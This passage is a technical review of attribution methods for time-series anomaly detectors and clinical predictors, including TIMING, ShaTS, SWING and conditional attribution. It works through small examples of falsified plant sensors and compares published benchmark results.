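$$\Phi(\tau,k)=\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\,x_{\tau,k}\int_0^1\frac{\partial s\bigl(\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\bigr)}{\partial x_{\tau,k}}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_{\tau,k}=1\right].$$

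The average runs over random choices of $M$ in which that reading moves. For hospital records with 48 hourly steps, the default is 50 stretches of 10 to 48 steps, each in a single channel. To save time, the software draws a new $M$ at every point along one path instead of repeating the whole integral for each $M$. An explanation takes about 0.04 seconds.

TIMING gives up completeness, meaning its attributions no longer have to add up to the gap between the observed score and the reference score. In the two-channel example, with the earlier reference values of 1, 1 and 2, A(5) gets 16 if both readings of A move and 12 if A(6) stays at 3. A(6) gets 0 if both move and −4 if A(5) stays at 3. If the cases are equally likely, A(5) ends up with 14 and A(6) with −2, which total 12, although the score rose by 16. TIMING's numbers can rank time steps, but an operator shouldn't read them as shares of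 the score.

Judging such a ranking takes a measure of how much the highly ranked readings matter to the model. Older tests remove all the top readings at once, so a reading that raises the output can cancel one that lowers it. *TIMING* proposes the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which removes readings one at a time, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and adds up the changes:

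$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert f(x^{\uparrow}_{k})-f(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\bigr\rVert_1 ,$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the window without its top $k$ readings. A higher CPD is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) does the same from the bottom of the ranking, and there a lower value is better, since removing unimportant readings should change little.

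The main test used a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. With 50 readings replaced by zero, TIMING had a CPD of 0.366, compared with 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.020 for WinIT and 0.015 for FIT. Zero is also where TIMING's path starts. When the test replaced readings with average values instead, TIMING's lead over integrated gradients shrank, with scores of 0.177 and 0.172 and a standard error of 0.011 on each. The lead was much larger for faults in a simulated boiler, where TIMING scored 1.259 and integrated gradients 0.759 with average values.

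A high CPD shows that the model relied on the chosen readings, which may not be the ones that produced the event. *TIMING* also used synthetic data in which a known reading determines the label at each step. ContraLSP, a competing method that learns which parts of the window to mask, had a recall of 0.85 for those readings, compared with 0.43 for TIMING. But TIMING had the higher CPD, 0.208 against 0.158. Both can be true because a trained classifier may rely on readings other than those that determined the labels. So the time step that most influenced an alarm's score may not be when the fault occurred.

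### Grouping readings before computing Shapley values

Another way to handle near-identical readings is to switch them in and out together. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) treats each group of readings as one player in the Shapley calculation. A group can be one time step with all its channels, one sensor or actuator with all its time steps, or a whole stage of the plant. In their test on SWaT with 10-second windows, coding the valve and pump states as separate yes/no inputs gave 69 inputs per step, or 690 entries per window. Grouping reduces these to 10 players for time steps, 44 for the sensors and actuators whose readings varied, or 6 for the stages.

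Grouping readings first can give different results from computing 690 Shapley values and adding them up. Suppose the detector whose score is 1 if any reading is false is given a window with five false tank levels and one false flow reading. If each reading is a player, each of the six gets 1/6, so the tank level totals 5/6 and the flow 1/6. If each channel is a player, each gets 1/2. Adding up afterwards gives more credit to a channel that has been false for longer, while grouping first treats the two channels as equally able to cause the alarm.

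To examine attributions to time steps, Franco de la Peña and colleagues moved the window forward one second at a time through the start or end of an attack. When an attack begins, the abnormal readings enter at the newest position and then move back one position per second. The ShaTS attributions moved with them, forming a diagonal band across the heatmap. In the last window that still raised an alarm for attack 1, only the oldest step contributed noticeably. Summed SHAP values showed the same transition less clearly. However, only 9 of the 21 detected attacks had a start or end in the test data. The evidence is also visual, and they do not report how many seconds the explanation was off.

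Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS ranked an attacked sensor or actuator first in 14 of the 21 attacks, against 6 for summed SHAP values, though a count from their attack-by-attack results gives 13 and 5. For plant stages, the figures were 19 and 8. Some of the advantage may come from sampling, because ShaTS used 880 sampled subsets for each of its 44 values, whereas SHAP used 3,428 for all 690 of its values together. Both methods took their replacement readings from 500 windows, of which 12.1% were anomalous, so the attributions partly reflect how one attack differs from others.

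Grouping also kept ShaTS's running time nearly constant when the window grew from 2 to 60 steps, because the number of sensors and actuators stayed at 44. SHAP computes more values as the window grows, and it soon took longer than the one second between readings. ShaTS users still have to choose between grouping by time and grouping by sensor, and neither shows which sensor mattered at which step.

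TASHAP, the attribution part of *TGTV*, uses longer blocks of time. Each window holds four seconds of drone telemetry, so each of its six segments lasts about two-thirds of a second. To find the value of a set $S$ of segments, it keeps those segments, fills the others from a training window $X_b$, and averages the detector's output over $B$ such windows:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\bigl(H(X,X_b,S)\bigr),\qquad B=2 .$$

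Here the operation $H$ splices the two windows together. An aircraft climbs, cruises and turns, so two training windows are a small sample of its normal behavior. If both come from level flight, a normal climb can look like a contribution to the anomaly.

TASHAP samples only four orders of the segments, so its estimates of their Shapley values can be imprecise. Suppose that either of two segments raises the score by 1 on its own, and that having both adds nothing more. Their true Shapley values are 0.5 each, but in any one order, whichever segment comes first gets the whole 1. With four random orders, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the same segment comes first every time and the other gets nothing. The chance of the correct equal split is only 3 in 8. Otherwise the values come out as 0.75 and 0.25, and any ranking of the two segments is due to sampling alone.

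This saving in computation is also hard to justify. Six segments have only 64 subsets, so an exact calculation with two training windows takes 128 runs of the detector, compared with up to 44 for four orders. The formula and written procedure in *TGTV* go through every subset, which conflicts with the four orders in its list of settings. If the software follows the formula, there is no error from sampling orders, but the small number of training windows is still a limitation. Either way, *TGTV* doesn't test whether the highest-ranked segment contains the onset of the fault.

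Splicing in segments from another window can also create jumps that never occur in flight, such as a 50-metre change in altitude between two samples. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains models that predict patients' survival, tries to account for the dependence between successive measurements. In synthetic tests, this helped recover the time-dependent inputs for only one of two leading models. *DynSurvX* (2026), also on survival prediction, divides each measurement's history into intervals and gives each interval its own Shapley value, so it does show which measurements mattered and when.

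### Explaining a rise in the score

The methods so far explain the level of the score, meaning how far it is above a reference score. An operator may care more about what has just changed. Suppose a drifting sensor has held the score at 9 for an hour, just under the threshold of 10, and a new fault then adds 3. An explanation of the level ranks the drifting sensor first, even though the new fault pushed the score over the threshold. Explaining the rise instead would rank the new fault first.

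The distinction comes from work on patient monitoring. Kim and colleagues point out in *Delta-XAI* that a 50% risk of sepsis is good news if the risk was 90% at the previous reading and bad news if it was 10%. An explanation of only the current 50% level can't distinguish these cases.

For integrated gradients and Shapley values with fixed reference values, explaining the change is simple: subtract the earlier attributions from the later ones. *Delta-XAI* proves that the result always splits into three parts. For windows of length $W$ ending at $T_1$ and $T_2$, with $\phi(t,k\mid T)$ for the attribution of channel $k$'s reading at time $t$ to the score at time $T$,

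$$s(T_2)-s(T_1)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1+1}^{T_2}\sum_k\phi(t,k\mid T_2)}_{\text{new readings}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=T_2-W+1}^{T_1}\sum_k\bigl[\phi(t,k\mid T_2)-\phi(t,k\mid T_1)\bigr]}_{\text{readings in both windows}}-\underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1-W+1}^{T_2-W}\sum_k\phi(t,k\mid T_1)}_{\text{readings that dropped out}} .$$

The two-channel detector uses only the newest readings and the ones before them, so its window has two steps. Integrated gradients with the earlier reference values give:

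| Steps compared | Score | New readings | Readings in both windows | Readings that dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0 to 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 6 | 4 to 16 | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| 6 to 7 | 16 to 16 | 0 | +16 | −16 |

The rise from step 5 to step 6 that triggers the alarm comes entirely from A(5), which was already in the window. Its effect grows because the detector now uses it to predict both channels. The score doesn't change from step 6 to step 7 because two large effects cancel as A(5) drops out and A(6), which is just as false, replaces it.

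DeltaSHAP, an earlier method from the same research group, covers only the newest readings. It runs the model once with these readings and once without them, then divides the difference among the channels using sampled Shapley values. In the run without them, it repeats each channel's last known value (forward-filling). On a task that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 24 hours, Kim and colleagues report explanations up to 62% better than those of existing methods and a 33% reduction in running time. DeltaSHAP also skips channels that were not measured at the latest step. This saves computation in a hospital, where laboratory results arrive irregularly, but not in a plant that logs every channel every second.

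Leaving out older readings makes DeltaSHAP fast but is a serious weakness for delayed alarms. At step 6 of the example, forward-filling leaves A(6) at 3 and B(6) at 2. The difference is therefore zero, and DeltaSHAP attributes nothing to any channel when the alarm sounds. It would have assigned 4 to A one step earlier, so an operator would need the explanations from before the alarm as well as the one at the alarm.

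*Delta-XAI*, which the group presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, keeps the whole history. Its central device is a wrapper, a small function placed around the model:

$$g(X)=s(\text{window ending at }T_2)-s(\text{window ending at }T_1).$$

The input $X$ is all the data in the two windows. Applying an attribution method to $g$ explains the change directly. Kim and colleagues adapted 14 methods this way. Ten needed no modifications, and the other four, including FIT, needed small ones. The windows must overlap, so this approach can't compare the present with a time more than one window ago.

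The wrapper matters most for methods whose attributions can't simply be subtracted. Dynamask, for instance, searches for a mask that shows which readings the model needs, and the masks for two windows come from separate searches. Subtracting one from the other gave a CPD of 0.14, while applying Dynamask to $g$ gave 11.72. (CPD and CPP figures from *Delta-XAI* are multiplied by 1,000.)

### SWING and the comparison of methods

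*Delta-XAI* also introduces a new method, Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING). Instead of starting from zero, SWING starts from a window that the system actually recorded. If $X_T$ is the window ending at time $T$, the basic path is

$$\gamma(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,X_{T-1}+\alpha\,X_T .$$

When the two times are further apart, the path passes through every recorded window between them. The intermediate inputs are therefore blends of neighbouring recorded windows, which should look more like normal input than a scaled-down copy does. SWING averages over paths that start just before each of the two times, so the attributions add up exactly to the change in the score.

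A position in the window gets no attribution if its value stays the same all along the path. A sensor that jumps to a false value and stays there will therefore stand out at the jump and then fade, even while the anomaly score remains high. This helps locate the onset of the fault but doesn't explain why the score stays high.

Kim and colleagues compared SWING with the 14 adapted methods on two hospital tasks, the prediction of deaths in MIMIC-III and of sepsis in a dataset called PhysioNet 2019. They explained the change between adjacent hourly steps and removed 50 readings by forward-filling. A selection of the results:

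| Method | MIMIC-III: CPD (higher is better) | MIMIC-III: CPP (lower is better) | PhysioNet: CPD | PhysioNet: CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 3.10 | 2.27 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 1.86 | 3.88 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 | 0.74 | 5.33 |
| Extrmask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 1.16 | 4.04 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 2.68 | 3.19 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 1.69 | 4.98 |
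| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | 0.71 | 3.81 |

Dynamask and Extrmask learn masks, while TimeX trains a second, more interpretable model to imitate the one being explained. On PhysioNet, integrated gradients, a 2017 method, beat all three, as well as FIT and WinIT. Results on MIMIC-III are mixed, with WinIT, TimeX and Extrmask scoring better on the CPD metric. Adapted integrated gradients can therefore beat newer methods, but which ones depends on the data.

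*Delta-XAI* adds further measures to address gaps in CPD. One averages CPD over the top-ranked reading, the top two and so on up to the top 50, which rewards a method for ranking the most important reading first. Another averages the attributions across neighbouring windows before computing CPD. A third is the correlation between the size of a reading's attribution and the change caused by removing that reading. On MIMIC-III, SWING had a correlation of 0.40, and the next best method had 0.28. SWING was best on most of the measures, though WinIT did better on MIMIC-III when the attributions were averaged across windows.

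The way of removing readings may favour SWING, because forward-filling replaces a reading with an earlier one, much as SWING's path does. Kim and colleagues had a good reason to choose forward-filling, which produces more realistic data. A score for unrealistic inputs was 0.093 with forward-filling, 0.222 with average values and 0.840 with zeros. The same group developed CPD, TIMING and SWING, so an independent comparison would be useful.

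SWING's lead also depends on the time gap between the two windows. At 24 hours, its CPD was 41.07, behind integrated gradients at 45.75 and TIMING at 58.83, although its CPP was still by far the best. Averaging over several paths caused part of the CPD loss. Without the averaging, SWING's CPD was 55.01, but its CPP was worse.

The synthetic Delayed Spike dataset comes closest to the problem of tracing an alarm back in time. Its label switches from 0 to 1 exactly two steps after a spike in one channel, so a good explanation should point to the spike, not the switch. Removing the readings that WinIT ranked highest changed the output the most, with a CPD of 426.69 against 317.95 for SWING. But removing the readings it ranked lowest changed the output almost as much, with a CPP of 398.05 against 3.35 for SWING, so WinIT's ranking was poor. *Delta-XAI* doesn't report how often each method ranked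 the spike first, which an operator would want to know.

### Classifiers, risk predictors and anomaly detectors

Most of these tests explained models that had learned from labelled examples of the outcome, not detectors that had learned only what is normal:

| Method | What it explains | Model in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| FIT and WinIT, as tested in *TIMING* and *Delta-XAI* | Shift in the prediction | Classifiers and clinical risk predictors |
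| TIMING | Level | Classifiers, including boiler and wafer faults, and a clinical risk predictor |
| ShaTS | Level | Classifier trained on labelled SWaT attacks |
| TASHAP | Level | Anomaly score from prediction and reconstruction errors |
| DeltaSHAP | Effect of the newest readings | Clinical risk predictors |
| SWING | Change between two times | Clinical risk predictors and classifiers |

TASHAP is the only method here that its developers applied to an anomaly score of the kind described earlier, but it is also the only one whose attributions they didn't test. The ShaTS experiments used the right kind of plant, but the network was trained on labelled attacks from the same four days, and a real operator wouldn't have those labels.

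The difference may affect the results, because a classifier trained on sepsis cases has seen examples of deterioration, so its gradients around such cases reflect something it learned. A detector trained on normal operation raises an alarm when a window is unlike its training data, and nothing in training constrained its gradients there. SWING's realistic path offers less protection for such a detector, because once a fault has begun, the earlier windows on the path are abnormal too.

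Applying the wrapper to a detector takes little programming, since $g$ can subtract two anomaly scores just as it subtracts two probabilities. For a forecasting detector, however, the inputs must include the newest readings, because gradients for the window alone miss a false reading at the step when it arrives, as in the two-channel example.

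## Mathematical analysis: how the choice of normal reference values changes the answer

Each attribution in the two-channel example so far compares the attack with the same normal readings, 1 for channel A and 2 for channel B. Different reference values can move all of the blame from A to B, even when the detector, the window and the attribution method stay the same. The choice of function to explain also matters. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients can explain either a detector's prediction or its error, and an explanation of the prediction may have nothing to do with the anomaly.

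### Explaining a prediction and explaining its error

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) studies a model $f(x)$ that predicts one quantity $y$, such as a building's electricity use, from inputs such as temperature and time of day. An anomaly is a large gap between $f(x)$ and the observed $y$. The paper calls an attribution method deviation-agnostic if its attributions don't depend on $y$, and proves that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all have this property.

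The two-channel detector contains such a model. It predicts B by doubling A's previous reading, so $f(x)=2x$. During the attack $x$ is 3, so the prediction is 6. With a reference value of 1 for $x$, the attributions for three possible readings of B are:

| Observed $y$ | Gap $f(x)-y$ | LIME slope | Integrated gradients and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | −4 | 2 | 4 |

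The prediction is much too high in the top row and much too low in the bottom row. In the middle row it is exact, so there is no error to explain, but $x$ still gets an attribution of 4.

Applying the methods to the gap $f(x)-y$ instead of $f(x)$ doesn't help. Integrated gradients use the gradient with respect to $x$, and subtracting $y$ leaves that gradient unchanged. Shapley values use differences between two outputs, and $y$ cancels in each difference. LIME fits a line to the outputs, and subtracting the same $y$ from all of them changes only the line's intercept, not its slope.

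Idé and Abe also tested this on a wave-shaped function of two inputs. They held the inputs at a point where the function is 0 and set the observed value to +1 and then to −1. All the existing methods gave identical attributions for the two cases.

On real data the problem was less severe. Idé and Abe took the five most anomalous cases from each of three datasets, two on housing and one on diabetes, and compared the methods with a deviation-sensitive one of their own. LIME's top quarter of inputs overlapped with that method's by 80% to 100%, and the top quarter for Shapley values overlapped by 67% to 80%. The signs were less consistent, with LIME's matching for only 48% of the inputs on the California housing data. Deviation-agnostic methods may therefore find the important inputs without showing whether they were too high or too low, although agreement with another method doesn't prove that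 either one is correct.

The proofs also don't carry over to the squared error, which is what most of the detectors described earlier use as their score. As in the saliency-map formula earlier, the gradient of a squared error includes the gap as a factor, so the attributions do depend on $y$. Treating both $x$ and $y$ as inputs, with reference values of 1 and 2, gives the following for integrated gradients and Shapley values alike:

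| Observed $y$ | Squared error | Attribution to $x$ | Attribution to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | −16 | 32 |

When $y$ is 10, the raised $x$ gets a negative attribution because it moved the prediction closer to $y$. Idé and Abe's argument is therefore a good objection to explaining only the worst-predicted channel's output, the shortcut Fung and colleagues used on SWaT, but not to attributing the anomaly score itself.

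### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, proposed asking how much the inputs would have to change to make the observed $y$ a likely outcome. The answer is a list of corrections $\delta$, one for each input, that minimises

$$\frac{\bigl[y-f(x+\delta)\bigr]^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\nu\lVert\delta\rVert_1 .$$

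The fraction measures how badly the corrected prediction fits $y$, relative to the usual size $\sigma$ of the prediction error. The other two terms penalise large corrections, and the one with $\nu$ sets small corrections to zero.

For $f(x)=2x$ at $x=3$, with negligible penalties, the correction is −2 if $y$ is 2, zero if $y$ is 6, and +2 if $y$ is 10, so it depends on $y$ and has the right sign. With $\nu=0.4$, $\lambda=0$ and $y=2$, the correction shrinks to −1.9 for $\sigma=1$ and to −1.1 for $\sigma=3$. It shrinks more for $\sigma=3$ because a gap of 4 between $y$ and $f(x)$ is less surprising when predictions are usually poor.

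The corrections are easy to read because they are in the same units as the inputs. For one unusual district in the Boston housing data, Idé and Abe found a negative correction for the number of rooms, meaning that the homes had too many rooms for their low price. LIME gave the number of rooms a positive attribution because more rooms usually mean a higher price. Likelihood compensation only needs to run the model, since it estimates gradients from small changes to the inputs. If no nearby input would produce the observed $y$, the search stops where the function is flat, and the correction closes only part of the gap between the prediction and $y$.

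The method attributes the anomaly only to the inputs, so it effectively treats $y$ as correct apart from ordinary noise. That makes sense for a trusted electricity meter, but in a water plant any channel could be false. Suppose an attacker leaves A at 1 and falsifies B to 6. Likelihood compensation would correct A from 1 to 3, although A is healthy, while raw-error ranking and attribution of the squared error would both identify B. Idé and Abe reply that if $y$ is wrong by far more than the expected noise, the problem is ill-posed for any attribution method. That is true for methods that consider only the inputs, but not for those that can also attribute part of the score to $y$, as in the table above.

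### One alarm with four reference values

Idé and Abe's other objection, that the reference values are arbitrary, does apply to the anomaly score. Suppose the two-channel plant has two normal operating modes and spends half its time in each. In the low mode A is 1 and B is 2, and in the high mode A is 5 and B is 10. The plant is in the low mode when the attacker falsifies A to 3. At step 6 the score is 16, and integrated gradients divide it as follows:

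| Reference values | A, B | A(5) | A(6) | B(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mode | 1, 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| High mode | 5, 10 | −16 | 0 | 32 |
| Average of the two modes | 3, 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Zero | 0, 0 | 24 | 0 | −8 |

All four reference windows have an anomaly score of 0, and the attributions in each row add up to 16. Two of these rows rank the healthy channel first, but neither a completeness check nor a check that the detector scores the reference as normal would reveal this.

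The meaning of an all-zero reference also depends on how the software scales the data. If it subtracts each channel's average, zero is the average reading. If it maps each channel's range to 0 to 1, zero is the lowest reading in the training data. Idé and Abe's diabetes data was scaled the second way, so their all-zero reference was no longer the average.

Using an average as the reference value can hide a fault. This plant never runs with A at 3, but 3 is the average, so the false reading looks normal. Computing the attributions for each mode and then averaging them gives the same result here: A gets (16 − 16)/2 = 0 and B gets (0 + 32)/2 = 16. Idé and Abe call this approach expected integrated gradients and prove that it matches Shapley values up to second-order terms.

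Similar cancellation occurred in the Boston data. For one unusual district, the number of rooms had a large attribution when the reference was the average district, but almost none when attributions were averaged over many reference districts. The averaged attribution was also unstable, since its standard deviation across ten random samples of 100 districts was larger than the attribution itself.

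### Looking for the nearest normal reading

*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) uses the normal observation closest to the anomaly as the reference for integrated gradients. The method clusters the training observations that the detector rates as most normal and keeps a few from each cluster, so that rare operating modes have references too. In the two-mode plant, the window with A at 3 and B at 2 is much closer to the low mode than to the high one, so this method correctly attributes the anomaly to A.

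Sipple and Youssef prove that two reference points from the same mode give nearly the same attributions if they are close enough together, equally far from the anomaly and equally normal. There is no such guarantee for reference points from different modes. In their illustration, an anomaly is equally far from normal points in two modes, and the attribution falls entirely on one variable or entirely on another, depending on which point is the reference. They accept both answers as valid, which would not help a technician decide which instrument to check.

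They tested the method on a ventilation unit with a faulty temperature sensor and a small aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. Technicians marked the relevant variables, and the error was the average absolute difference between the attributions and these labels:

| Data | Variables | Integrated gradients, nearest normal point | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 16 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |
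| Ventilation unit | 12 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |

The labels for each anomaly add up to 1, so an explanation that assigned zero to every variable would have an error of 1/16, or 6.25%, on the aircraft and 1/12, or 8.3%, on the ventilation unit. Integrated gradients did only slightly better than this, and SHAP and LIME did worse. A method can have a high error and still rank the right variables first, because the error also counts small attributions spread over the others. The 854 anomalous observations come from just two faults. The comparison also changes both the attribution method and the reference, so we can't tell from it how much the nearest normal point contributed.

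Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, argue that the best reference also depends on which readings stay in place. The Shapley formula needs a score $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of channels that keep their observed readings. To compute it, they search for nearby values of the other channels that make the anomaly score as low as possible:

$$v(S)=\min_{y\ \text{near}\ x,\; y_S=x_S} s(y).$$

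In the two-channel example, keeping only A at 3 lets the search set B to 6, which lowers the score to 0. Keeping only B at 2 lets it set A to 1, which also gives 0. The score is 16 only when both channels keep their observed values, so each gets 8. This equal split fairly describes a broken relation between two channels, since changing either one restores the relation. Choosing between the two changes requires other information, such as the plant's operating modes or the channels' readings a few seconds earlier.

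### Replacing a suspect stretch of data

A single reference point ignores how readings develop over time. Trifunov, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution of Multivariate Time Series using Counterfactual Reasoning*, generate a normal replacement for a whole interval. Their detector looks for the interval whose data differ most from the rest of the recording. The attribution method then works in three steps:

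1. Choose one or more variables and remove their values from the suspect interval.
2. Draw new values from a normal distribution fitted to the rest of the recording, taking into account the variables that stay in place and the readings just before and after the interval.
3. Recompute the anomaly score. A large drop means that the replaced variables contributed strongly.

Trifunov and colleagues applied this to daily measurements from a German forest site during the European heatwave of 2003. The detector gave July and August a score of 142.57. Replacing the vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how dry the air is, lowered the score to 51.17. Also replacing precipitation lowered it to 30.13, and replacing air temperature as well lowered it to 18.60. When they instead compared each variable separately with its usual distribution, the exchanges of carbon and latent heat between the forest and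 the air looked most anomalous. The dry-air explanation fits what climate researchers know about the event, but there are no labels to check it against.

Testing every combination of up to three of the six variables took 41 sets of replacements. Testing just the single channels and pairs among SWaT's 51 channels would take 1,326.

Gradient descent can find a replacement without trying every combination. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, adjust an anomalous window step by step until an autoencoder no longer flags it. To keep the explanation short, they change only channels whose reconstruction error is high through most of the window. They tested this on SKAB, a benchmark from a small rig with a water tank, a pump and eight sensor signals, and on data from a truck:

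| Data | Channels the method may change | Windows that become normal | Share of signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAB | All | 72% | 100% |
| SKAB | High error only | 67% | 16% |
| Truck | All | 93% | 99% |
| Truck | High error only | 99% | 17% |

On both datasets, changing about a sixth of the signals worked nearly as well as changing all of them, or better. In one truck example, the method restored the lost correlation between two signals, which pointed to a broken sensor.

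However, a successful replacement doesn't prove that the method changed the right channel. The method selects channels by raw error, so at step 6 of the two-channel example it would choose B, set it to 6 and bring the score to zero, even though A is the false channel. Success also doesn't make an alarm more believable. On SKAB, the method found a normal replacement for 68% of the windows in true alarms and 68% of those in false alarms.

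### Marginal and conditional attribution

Mishra and colleagues use real normal windows as replacements and choose them to match the current state of the plant. Let $W_j$ be the readings of channel $j$ in the window $W$, and let $W_{-j}$ be the readings of all the other channels. Marginal attribution replaces $W_j$ with that channel's readings $W'_j$ from any normal window, whatever the other channels are doing:

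$$\phi_j^{\text{marg}}=\mathbb{E}_{W'_j\sim p(W_j)}\bigl[s(W)-s(W_{-j},W'_j)\bigr].$$

Conditional attribution draws the replacement from normal windows in which the other channels look as they do now:

$$\phi_j^{\text{cond}}=\mathbb{E}_{W'_j\sim p(W_j\mid W_{-j})}\bigl[s(W)-s(W_{-j},W'_j)\bigr].$$

In the two-mode plant, with A falsified to 3 and B at 2, the score is 16. Marginal attribution replaces A with 1 half the time and 5 half the time, which gives scores of 0 and 64. Their average is 32, so A gets 16 − 32 = −16, as if the false reading had made the window look more normal. Conditional attribution replaces A with 1, because B is 2 only in the low mode. The score then drops to 0, so A gets 16 − 0 = 16. B gets 0 under both methods because the score is 16 whether B is 2 or 10.

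Mishra and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two attributions can differ:

$$\bigl|\phi_j^{\text{cond}}-\phi_j^{\text{marg}}\bigr|\le L\cdot W_1\bigl(p(W_j\mid W_{-j}),\,p(W_j)\bigr).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If channel $j$ is independent of the other channels, the distributions are identical, and so are the attributions. The proof assumes that the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that changing channel $j$'s readings by some amount changes the score by at most $L$ times that amount.

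For the two-mode plant, taking $L$ from the values of A between the two modes gives a limit of 64, while the actual difference for A is 32. A squared error gets steeper as it grows, so no single $L$ covers all possible readings. Using a range wide enough to include extreme readings can make the limit too loose to be useful. Mishra and colleagues call the difference a bias of marginal attribution. The theorem limits the size of this difference but doesn't show that the conditional answer is more accurate.

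In practice nobody knows the conditional distribution, so their method searches the normal recording for the three most similar windows, leaving out the channel under examination. Comparing 50 steps of 51 channels directly is unreliable because irrelevant fluctuations affect the distance, so they first compress each window to eight numbers with a variational autoencoder or to ten with UMAP, a technique designed to keep similar windows close together. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) had already matched SHAP's replacement data to the anomaly, using a weighted cosine similarity.

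### Results on SWaT and MSDS

Mishra and colleagues tested both versions on SWaT and on MSDS, a set of measurements from a distributed computing system. They explained a variational autoencoder's scores and compared the results with Kernel SHAP and with ShaTS, which groups readings before computing Shapley values. The top-k recall figures below include a random ranking for comparison:

| Method | SWaT: top 3 | SWaT: top 5 | SWaT: top 10 | MSDS: top 3 | MSDS: top 5 |
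|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.311 | 0.467 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 | 0.915 | 0.986 |
| Conditional, autoencoder | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Conditional, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

The table leaves out top-10 recall on MSDS, which is 1.000 for every method because the data have only ten variables and any ranking includes them all. The top-3 results on MSDS leave little room for improvement over ShaTS. SWaT is the harder test, and Kernel SHAP did no better than chance on it.

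The conditional method's top-3 recall of 0.537 on SWaT is an average over attacks with very different results. The method ranked all the tampered channels in the top three for 17 of the 36 attacks, some but not all of them for 5, and none for 14. Its lead over ShaTS, 0.144, is equivalent to about five attacks. The table shows the detector for which this lead was largest. With four other detectors, the autoencoder version beat ShaTS by 0.083 to 0.093.

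Mishra and colleagues also measured how much of the total attribution went to the correct channels when they appeared in the top three. The average was 24.5% for the conditional method with the autoencoder and 12.2% for ShaTS. In one attack on the level sensor LIT-301, that sensor received 89% of the attribution, so an operator would have had a clear channel to investigate. In an attack on the valve MV-101, the valve ranked in the top three with only 15%.

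Top-3 recall also depended on the settings. Using only the most similar window lowered it to 0.472, while using ten or more raised it slightly, to 0.550. Shortening the detector's window from 50 steps to five raised recall to 0.592, and lengthening it to 200 lowered it to 0.287. Explaining one SWaT window took about 22 seconds, nearly the same as ShaTS and slightly longer than Kernel SHAP, which took 19.

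These results don't isolate the benefit of choosing similar windows, because Kernel SHAP and ShaTS also differ from the conditional method in how they compute attributions. A direct test would compare similar normal windows with randomly chosen ones, using the same method for both. Mishra and colleagues made that comparison, but they report it as two heatmaps, without recall figures. The heatmap for similar windows has fewer false positives.

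### When the other channels are wrong too

Conditional attribution uses the other channels to choose a replacement value, but some of those channels may be false or disturbed during an anomaly. Suppose the attacker sets A to 5 instead of 3, while B stays at 2. The score is now 64. To explain A, the method finds normal windows where B is 2 and replaces A with 1, which lowers the score to 0. To explain B, it finds normal windows where A is 5. These come from the high mode, so it replaces B with 10, which also lowers the score to 0. Both channels therefore get an attribution of 64, even though only A is false.

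More healthy channels would help, because if 49 other channels were all in their low-mode state, one false reading would have little influence on the search. Most SWaT attacks tamper with a single point, which helps the method at first, but the disturbance then spreads through the plant, as it did in the tank attack described earlier.

Something similar may have happened in the heatwave analysis. Replacing only air temperature lowered the score only slightly, from 142.57 to 140.99, which is odd for a heatwave. The likely reason is that the replacement temperatures had to fit the extremely dry air still in the data. Such dry air usually comes with hot weather, so the "normal" replacement was probably hot too. Replacing several variables together avoids this only if the analyst includes all the affected ones.

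The misleading Shapley results that Blum and colleagues found for two correlated sensors have the same source. Their anomaly score is the negative log-probability of the readings, so part of the healthy sensor's Shapley value measures how surprising its reading is given the attacked sensor's reading. Suppose both sensors normally have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of $\rho$. If the healthy sensor reads 0 and the attacked one reads $a$, then, leaving out constants,

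$$\phi_{\text{healthy}}=\frac{\rho^2a^2}{4(1-\rho^2)},\qquad \phi_{\text{attacked}}=\frac{(2-\rho^2)a^2}{4(1-\rho^2)} .$$

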